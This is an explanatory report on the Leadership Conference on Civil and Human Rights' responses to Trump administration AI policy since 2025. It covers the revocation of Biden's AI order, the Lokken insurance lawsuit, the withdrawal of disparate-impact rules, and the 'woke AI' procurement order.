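# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Trump administration AI policy since 2025

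## The coalition and its response to the revocation of Biden's AI order

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, founded in 1950, is a coalition of more than 240 national organizations in the United States. Its stated purpose is to advance and defend the rights of everyone in the country. Maya Wiley is its president. Since January 2025, the coalition has opposed four Trump administration actions on artificial intelligence (AI). The administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, withdrew federal rules against practices that look neutral but harm some groups more than others, published an AI Action Plan alongside an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing, and tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

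The coalition and its Education Fund launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (the Center) in September 2023 as a hub for research and advocacy. The coalition's and the Center's publications differ in whose views they represent. Official statements, often in Wiley's name, give the coalition's view. A joint letter commits the organizations that signed it. Commissioned reports give the views of the people who wrote them, so a strong claim in one isn't automatically coalition policy.

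### What Biden's order required, and of whom

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot repeal a statute, and a later president can revoke it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and includes a section on equity and civil rights. That section targeted algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group.

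Most of the civil rights provisions required a named official to produce a document, such as guidance or a plan. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to explain how tenant screening can violate fair housing law, for instance by using eviction and criminal records. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to publish a plan for states and localities that use algorithms to run public benefits, with checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. On lending, the order only "encouraged" the federal regulators of housing finance and consumer finance to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their underwriting models for bias.

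The order's firmest requirements covered the government's own use of AI. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, to write minimum practices for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These included checking data quality, "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination", telling people when AI was in use, monitoring it after launch, and letting people appeal to a human. OMB issued the practices on March 28, 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10, which gave practical force to the order's protections against discrimination by federal agencies. The law journal article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) classes such memos as "intermediate instruments", which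 turn high-level principles into procedures agencies can follow.

Biden's order required companies developing powerful AI models to report to the government on the systems' capabilities and security risks, according to *Trump Administration Executive Orders Seek to Deregulate Artificial Intelligence*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. That requirement had little to do with discrimination, and nothing in the order's civil rights section required an ordinary employer, landlord or insurer to test a system for bias.

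The coalition had written to the White House in 2023 asking for civil rights measures in the order, and it welcomed the result. In The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*, Wiley called the order "a real step forward" but warned that it should not be the only one. She wanted Congress to pass comprehensive civil rights legislation, including protection against "unintentional, group based harms". The coalition also praised the OMB memo, which came out five months later. In The Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, Wiley said federal agencies could use procurement to hold the industry more accountable. She again wanted Congress to address commercial uses of AI.

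### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled more than 75 Biden actions.

Agencies had finished much of the one-off work by the time Trump revoked the order. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that, according to the Biden administration, agencies had met their goals under the order except for a few with 2025 deadlines. The revocation also did not undo what agencies had already put in place, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) pointed out, and the OMB memo was still in effect on January 21.

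On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "global AI dominance". The order also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI, and called for an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025).

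In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the administration gave two reasons for revoking Biden's order. It said the order put "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and would have stifled innovation, and that American AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The complaint that the Biden order was burdensome has some basis in its reporting requirement for model developers. It applies poorly to the civil rights provisions, which mostly assigned tasks to cabinet secretaries. The complaint about bias is hard to assess because Order 14179 defines only one term, "artificial intelligence," and does not identify any biased system or any provision of the Biden order that would have produced one.

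### The statement of January 21

Wiley issued the coalition's response on January 21, 2025, between the two Trump orders, so it addresses the revocation but not the later order. Only one paragraph is about AI, and most of the statement concerns the pardons for the January 6 rioters, birthright citizenship, and diversity programs.

The Leadership Conference argued that Washington, as "one of the largest consumers" of AI products, has a responsibility to set the standard for everyone who builds, deploys or buys them. A vendor that must test its hiring software for bias to win a federal contract will probably sell the tested version to private employers too, since keeping two versions costs money. Brookings similarly noted that vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private clients. But it added that OMB memos govern agencies, and that binding a contractor usually takes a clause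 in federal purchasing regulations or agency-specific rules.

Wiley went further, saying that rolling back the order leaves the door open for corporations to "run unchecked". That greatly overstates the effect, because the revocation repealed no statute, and civil rights, consumer and contract law continued to apply to companies. The revocation did remove the prospect of federal guidance and of stricter demands from the government as a large buyer, which were real losses for the coalition's side.

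She gave the example of Gene Lokken, saying "we know" that UnitedHealthcare denied him lifesaving care because "an algorithm inexplicably determined he wasn't worth it". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the company disputes it.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg in May 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to the federal government's traditional health insurance for older people. According to the insurance critic Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and the family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. This differs somewhat from Wiley's account, because Lokken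 did receive the care that the insurer refused to pay for.

His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm UnitedHealthcare, and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind a program called nH Predict. The program is predictive AI, which scores or ranks people or events. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarizes the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient needs after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company replaced doctors' judgment with this estimate and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. They also allege that the company knew the program was inaccurate, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time.

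That last number is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though it has been wrongly described online as a "90% error rate". Potter notes that, by the complaint's figures, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 10,000 denials would produce about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 cases are little evidence about the other 9,980, especially since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also normal among Medicare Advantage insurers. Across all of them in 2023, patients who appealed a refusal of advance approval won more than 80% of the time. The figure is good evidence that insurers wrongly deny a lot of care, but weak evidence about this particular algorithm.

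UnitedHealth says the program doesn't decide coverage. In a 2023 statement that the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reprinted, a spokesman said nH Predict is a guide to what help a patient may need. The company also maintains that qualified physicians make the medical decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In its latest formal reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but denies nearly everything else of substance.

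The program's projections may be closer to decisions than the company suggests. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. If staff face discipline for missing that target, the projection largely determines the decision, even if a doctor signs every denial. The court has not yet ruled on whether that happened here.

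The case has moved slowly and mostly in the plaintiffs' favor. In February 2025, about three weeks after Wiley's statement, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law preempted, or displaced, the state law they relied on. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court can check whether it kept that promise without regulating Medicare. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the four-level Medicare appeals process. They had alleged that the company issued new denials after successful appeals and paid off the few cases that got near the end.

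On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over many internal records, some from as early as 2017. ArentFox Schiff reports that she relied partly on a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

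### Would the order have covered an insurer?

Biden's AI order would not have directly addressed the Lokken lawsuit. The minimum practices applied to "Government uses of AI", and UnitedHealthcare is a private company. It also cut off Lokken's coverage well before Biden signed the order. None of the lawsuit's seven claims alleges discrimination. They concern contracts, bad faith and unfair business practices, so an order against algorithmic discrimination is poorly suited to a complaint that a program was rigid and wrong about everybody.

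The best case for Wiley's example involves HHS, the department that administers Medicare. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to use their civil rights offices against unlawful discrimination "and other harms" from AI in federal programs, and Medicare Advantage is arguably such a program. But the same provision excluded the agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers, the powers an insurer would worry about. The order also had HHS set up a task force to plan for AI in health care "delivery and financing", including benefits administration and human oversight, "possibly including regulatory action". The order could therefore have affected UnitedHealthcare through a task force, a strategic plan, and then a regulation, which HHS might not have written.

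The customer argument doesn't help much here. A UnitedHealth subsidiary runs nH Predict, and the other user Potter names is Humana, another private insurer. Federal purchasing standards have little effect on a tool that insurers run for themselves. Lokken's story is a much better argument for the law binding private companies that Wiley asked Congress for in 2023 than for keeping the order.

### What survived in April 2025

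Wiley also warned that without safeguards in the federal government's own rollout of AI, people could unfairly lose housing, health care or financial aid. That warning can be tested against OMB's replacement memos of April 3, 2025, which were far milder than the language of January. M-25-21 covers the use of AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. The White House (2025) presented them as a remedy for "unnecessary bureaucracy". Brookings compared them with the Biden versions and found the continuity more striking than the change.

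M-25-21 merges the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". ML Strategies (2025) summarizes the definition as covering systems whose output serves as the basis for decisions about civil rights, or about access to housing, insurance, credit, jobs and the like. Agencies must still test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment that addresses civil rights, monitor the system afterwards, and give affected people a route to human intervention. If an agency cannot control the risks, OMB requires it to stop using the system. Agencies can still get waivers, but they now have to disclose them publicly. These provisions make up most of what the coalition had praised in March 2024.

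The new memo is weaker in some ways. Brookings found that its list of example uses leaves out election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The compliance deadline also moved from December 2024 to April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new memo as similar in its elements to the old one but more flexible, with more left to each agency. Agencies could use that flexibility to tailor the rules sensibly or to avoid them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the memo's text.

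The list of high-impact uses includes the control of health insurance costs and underwriting, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. But the memo, like the one before it, binds federal agencies and does not cover a private insurer's own system, such as the one at issue in the Lokken case.

The most important change for the coalition is in the wording on discrimination. Biden's order called for practices against "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination", while M-25-21, as quoted by Winston & Strawn, calls on agencies to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination". Disparate-impact liability applies to neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. If a benefits-screening system unintentionally turned away far more disabled applicants than others, the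 older wording required the agency to look for that gap and reduce it. The agency's duty now depends on whether the law counts the gap as unlawful, and the administration would soon begin withdrawing the federal rules that treated such gaps as unlawful.

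## Disparate impact and the withdrawal of federal discrimination rules

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier at a North Carolina plant. It had introduced the tests on the day that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. Black workers met the requirements at much lower rates than white workers because of past discrimination in the state's schools, and the evidence showed no link between either requirement and job performance. The Court held unanimously that Title VII bars practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", so it didn't need to decide what the company intended.

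Later cases turned this into a three-step test. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked on racial justice in the Biden White House, explains it in a January 2026 report for the Center. Plaintiffs must first show a statistically significant disparity among those qualified for the job. The employer must then prove business necessity, meaning that the practice relates to the work. Even then, plaintiffs can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Courts use similar tests under several other statutes, though the burdens of proof vary.

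### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of the test, an employer uses a hiring tool to screen 2,000 applicants who all meet the basic requirements, 1,000 from each of two racial groups. The tool passes 300 people in group A and 180 in group B, so group B's pass rate is 60% of group A's. If race made no difference, random variation would typically move the two pass rates about 1.9 percentage points apart (the standard error). The actual difference is 12 points, or about six standard errors. Courts usually look for a disparity that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, or about two standard errors, so the applicants would easily meet that standard.

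The employer now shows that the tool predicts performance. Of the people it passes, 70% do well in the job, compared with 50% of those the company hired without it. That is a good business reason for using the tool, and the employer would win if the applicants had no further evidence or argument.

But the applicants' expert finds that the tool penalizes gaps in work history, which are more common in group B. She retrains the model without that input and checks it against past hires. The new version also passes 480 people, and 70% of them do well, but it passes 260 from group A and 220 from group B. The ratio is now about 0.85 and the difference is 4 points. The employer loses the case if it refuses to adopt the new model.

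The employer doesn't have to reach equal pass rates, and its hires are as good as before. But 40 fewer people in group A pass, and much of the constitutional argument about disparate impact is over whether the law may pressure an employer to make that choice.

### What the administration withdrew

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order could not repeal Title VII or any other statute, so it targeted enforcement and regulations. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) lists the main instructions. Agencies had to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent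 judgments that relied on the theory. The Attorney General had to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans race discrimination by anyone receiving federal money.

The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. It deleted both a 1966 ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have discriminatory effects and a paragraph that allowed, and sometimes required, affirmative action. Agencies normally have to propose a rule and take public comments, but the department relied on an exception for rules about grants, loans, benefits and contracts, and made the change effective the same day. Opponents, including the coalition, therefore had no comment period in which to object.

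The Department of Justice has a serious legal argument based on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). In that case, the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the impact regulations forbid conduct the statute permits. The Court assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid, but ruled that only the government, not private individuals, could enforce them. The department describes its enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic", and counts just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of every kind across fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Its rule ended a power it seldom used, though police departments and other grant recipients had to comply with the regulations until then.

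The change to lending rules affects far more people. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) adopted the proposal unchanged.

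The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the credit statute. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that discrimination statutes cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of an action and when that reading fits their purpose. The employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the housing statute covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. The CFPB argues that such reports cannot make up for the missing words.

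Opponents have a good answer, which is that in the same 2015 case the Court read another section of the housing act, on real estate loans and similar transactions, to cover disparate impact even though its wording is close to the credit act's. The bureau replies that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without impact liability, and that the credit act has nothing comparable. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found impact liability in the credit act and two have assumed it, while the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The administration's arguments from the text of Title VI and the credit act are much stronger than the order's general attack on the doctrine, because they can succeed even if disparate impact is fair and constitutional.

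The credit rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced the first, in Washington, on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case proceeds, and that briefing runs until January 12, 2027. It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

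### Why Bains thinks AI needs the doctrine

Wiley had asked Congress in 2023 for protection against unintentional harms to groups, and Bains makes the detailed legal case for it. He argues that laws against disparate treatment work badly on AI because they usually require proof of intent. A developer with no wish to discriminate may still train a model on data that reflects past discrimination. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to mark down women's résumés. A health care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it measured need by past spending, and the health system had spent less on those patients.

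A model can also use race indirectly, for instance through ZIP codes, and rejected applicants usually can't see how it works. Companies treat their models as trade secrets, and some models are too complex for even their developers to interpret. A disparate-impact claim can get plaintiffs into discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, and they may find proof of intentional discrimination there that they could not have found otherwise.

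The Department of Justice points out that people can still use data on unequal outcomes to help prove discriminatory intent, but a plaintiff who has only that data may not get far enough in court to obtain the rest of the evidence.

Bains also argues that liability gives companies a reason to test their models before launch. Without it, a company may be safer not looking for disparities, because finding one and ignoring it could create evidence against the company. Some market evidence supports his view. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* notes that the credit rule would affect the firms that lenders hire to check for violations. Two such firms, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the first lawsuit. They have a commercial interest in the case because lenders pay them for testing. It is less clear how much testing will disappear. Some commenters told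 the CFPB that banks would keep their programs because housing law and state law still expose them to impact claims.

The technical part of the argument concerns what researchers call model multiplicity. According to research that Bains quotes, developers can nearly always build several different models that predict the same thing equally well. Inputs tend to overlap, so a developer can often drop or reweight one without losing much information, as with the work-history gaps. Developers can also train a second model to detect bias in the first, then adjust the first. They can therefore realistically look for a less discriminatory alternative, but they may not find one, because two equally accurate models may have the same disparity, or the fairer one may be slightly less accurate.

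### Four disputes over algorithms

When Bains wrote in January 2026, none of his four main examples had produced a court ruling that an algorithm unlawfully discriminated. They are better evidence that disparate-impact claims get companies to answer questions, pay settlements and change their systems.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday and got none of them. One rejection came within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent but let his disparate impact claims continue. The judge also ruled that an AI vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed other people to join the age claim, and in July ordered Workday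 to list the employers that had turned on its AI screening features. The case was still at that stage in Bains's account. It directly supports Bains's point about intent, because Mobley would have had little left without the impact claims.

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, was turned down for an apartment after SafeRent's tenant-screening system gave her a low score, even though she had paid her rent for 16 years. Her lawsuit alleged that the system ignored the voucher, although vouchers pay about 73% of the rent on average, and that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. The Justice Department supported her claims in 2023. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have outside experts validate its future scoring systems. Bains calls the case "a textbook example" of algorithmic discrimination, though the settlement leaves the allegation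 unproved.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General that its AI was more likely to deny loans to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white applicants, or to give them worse terms. Earnest had also allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact, and it agreed to start doing so. The payment also settled other consumer protection claims.

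The dispute over Upstart, which uses AI to make lending decisions, never became a lawsuit in Bains's account, but it is the most useful of the four for understanding less discriminatory alternatives. In 2020 an advocacy group calculated that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart changed how it used education data and agreed to an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The firm found no proxies for race in the model, but it found that Black applicants were approved at lower rates and that alternative models would narrow the gap.

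Upstart adopted the monitor's testing methods but rejected the alternative models because they would predict defaults and early repayments less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and argued that the law required the switch if the alternative would probably serve the business equally well. Upstart's objection has some merit because small errors add up across many loans. But if any measurable loss of accuracy excuses a company, it can reject nearly every alternative. No court settled the question in this dispute, so Bains's case for fairer models is strongest where they are as accurate as the models they would replace.

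### The administration's objections

The order claims that disparate-impact law creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever outcomes differ at all, and that it has discouraged employers from using legitimate job-related tests. A more careful version of this complaint is that an organization can be liable for a disparity it doesn't know about, has to pay for an analysis to find it, and may abandon a good test to avoid defending it in court.

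Bains replies that a plaintiff must show a significant disparity before the company has to justify anything. He writes that companies acting in good faith typically have little trouble proving business necessity, while finding a viable alternative can be "complicated and expensive" for the plaintiff. He is right about the legal test. But if companies usually win this easily, the threat of liability gives them less reason to test their models, which weakens his other argument.

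He also says that the law tolerates considerable differences in outcomes. This is less reassuring for a large AI platform than for a small employer, because even tiny differences become statistically significant in large samples. With 100,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 30% and 29.4% would be about three standard errors apart, so a significance test alone would flag a trivial gap. Courts therefore also need to ask whether a gap is large enough to matter. The federal hiring guidelines of 1978 used a pass-rate ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for this. The original gap in the worked example falls below that threshold, but this one does not.

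The administration also says that disparate-impact law leads to racial balancing even if nobody imposes a quota, because the safest way to avoid a lawsuit over unequal outcomes is to make the outcomes equal. The Department of Justice argues that organizations will then treat people differently by race, which Title VI forbids. Bains answers that the law doesn't demand parity, that Title VII expressly bans quotas, and that removing an unnecessary barrier makes the process fairer for everyone. He adds that quotas make no sense when an algorithm is valuing a house or predicting cancer risk. The incentive the administration describes is plausible, but it's much harder to say how often it changes decisions. Opponents of the credit rule complained to the CFPB that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits.

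The most far-reaching claim is that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It draws on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate scored high enough for promotion and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled for the firefighters who had done well because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a suit. Scalia went further, arguing that if the law makes employers look at racial outcomes and change their decisions because of them, it requires "racial decisionmaking". In the worked example, the employer would be choosing the second model because of its racial results, at the expense of 40 people in group A. The Department of Justice also cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against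 race-conscious admissions at Harvard, in which the Court said equal protection must mean the same thing for everyone.

Bains replies that a law can be meant to promote fairness between races without sorting individuals by race. He first cites a Texas policy of admitting the top 10% of every high school class to the state university, which was meant to increase diversity. He notes that no justice questioned it in two cases about the university's admissions. That is weak support, because the student who brought those cases was challenging a different part of the system. The 2015 housing case is much better evidence, because the Court upheld disparate impact despite arguments in several briefs that it was unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that limits on the doctrine, such as the rule that a statistical disparity isn't enough on its own, avoid "serious constitutional questions".

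*Ricci* also helps Bains more than Scalia's concurrence suggests. The majority said employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. An employer that compares two models and picks the fairer one before screening anyone is in a much safer position than New Haven, which discarded results that people had already earned. Bains describes current law correctly, but the present Court could change it. Kennedy's opinion had only a 5–4 majority, he has since retired, and the Harvard decision came later.

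### How much of the law remains

Bains writes that, despite the federal retreat, disparate-impact liability "remains the law". *Trump's Executive Order*, a chapter The Leadership Conference published online, says that private parties and state attorneys general can still enforce it in employment, housing and lending. This is plainly right for employment, because the doctrine is in the text of Title VII and only Congress or the courts can remove it. In housing, people can still sue under the 2015 decision.

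Disparate impact liability in lending is much less certain than it was in January 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act hasn't changed, and courts can reject the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of it, but under the regulation now in force, the act does not recognize disparate impact claims. The act also protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Student loan applicants generally can't, and student loans were the subject of both the Earnest and the Upstart disputes.

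The claim fails under Title VI for recipients of Justice Department money. Suppose a police department uses its Justice Department grant to buy software that sends officers disproportionately to Black neighborhoods, though no one intended that result. Residents have been unable to enforce the disparate-impact regulations themselves since *Sandoval*, as Bains acknowledges in a note. The Justice Department could enforce those regulations until it deleted them in December 2025. Residents would now need evidence of intent or a different law.

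The loss of federal enforcement matters even where private suits survive, because agencies can investigate before they sue and spread the cost of expert analysis across many cases. Someone like Mobley has to find a lawyer willing to take on a large software company. States can replace some of the lost enforcement. Massachusetts relied on its own law as well as the federal credit act against Earnest, and the credit rule doesn't change the state law. But the April 2025 order also directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state disparate-impact laws.

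## The AI Action Plan and the "woke AI" procurement order

While drafting the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January 2025, the administration also asked for advice on a national strategy for AI research. The Leadership Conference and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) responded jointly in May. They asked the government to fund research on detecting algorithmic discrimination. They also wanted AI systems developed in publicly funded research to explain their outputs and give people a way to challenge decisions. They cited the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers how to find and manage bias, as a good example of existing work.

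On March 15, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2025) filed a joint comment on the Action Plan with the Japanese American Citizens League and the National Consumer Law Center. The three groups asked for independent audits, a search for less discriminatory algorithms, and government purchasing that protects civil rights. The coalition did not sign the comment, but in October it signed an NFHA letter that referred to the comment approvingly.

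### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. It mostly recommends actions that agencies would still have to carry out. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), one recommendation is that NIST should revise the framework the coalition had praised "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

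The plan also opposes sending AI-related federal funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". More narrowly, it recommends that OMB work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make an award less effective. The plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so a state that requires bias audits of hiring software can't tell from the text which term applies to its law.

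### What the order covers

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that developers have built according to two principles. LLMs are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind chatbots.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

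That last exception gives a partial defense to a developer that publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The order told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents of this kind. The defense is only partial because the ban on favoring "dogmas" has no such exception.

The order gives three examples of biased output. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third generated a response that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of these examples involve images, but the order's binding rule covers language models. The order left OMB to suggest when agencies should extend the principles to other kinds of AI.

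The order applies only to what companies sell to the federal government, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. It told OMB to account for technical limits and give vendors latitude. But a vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time must pay the cost of removing its model.

### From the order to contracts

OMB issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Since its release, agencies have had to put requirements based on the two principles into every new solicitation for an LLM. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. They have to add the terms to existing contracts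 only "to the extent practicable", and before any extension. The memo exempts national security systems, free open-source models, and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. It expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for complaints about outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to comply with rules from nonfederal governments. That wording covers American states as well as foreign countries, so a vendor might have to tell a federal buyer that it had adjusted its model to satisfy a state law against algorithmic discrimination.

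The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then began writing a standard clause. A White House official had said when the order came out that he expected this, according to Government Executive (2025). The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the order. It applied the two principles to every "AI system" and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma. Under that draft, even a company selling software that scores benefit claims would have had to promise ideological neutrality.

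Industry objected to the draft's breadth, and GSA published a narrower version on June 17, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision covers only LLMs that process government data and drops the reference to DEI. A vendor would owe removal costs only if it failed to fix a problem after receiving written notice. GSA took comments on this version until August 3.

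It is unclear how strictly agencies will enforce the principles. In March 2026, Hickok argued in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB had left a "massive loophole" for existing contracts, because most major developers already had contracts. She also objected that OMB relies on vendors' own test scores and doesn't require independent evaluation of LLMs. Her main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its statements about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points.

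Agencies were still using Grok widely when Hickok wrote. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency, so OMB's deadline for adding the new terms may not come until 2027. One contract can't prove that enforcement is partisan, and some of the use she describes is military and may fall under the national security exemption. But if the administration cared equally about every kind of ideological bias, it would have had good reason to start with Grok.

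### Can a model be neutral?

The administration has a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. As a customer, the government needs accurate answers and shouldn't have to buy a model that its developer has secretly biased. If a model gets the Founding Fathers wrong because its developer put diversity ahead of accuracy, a buyer is entitled to complain.

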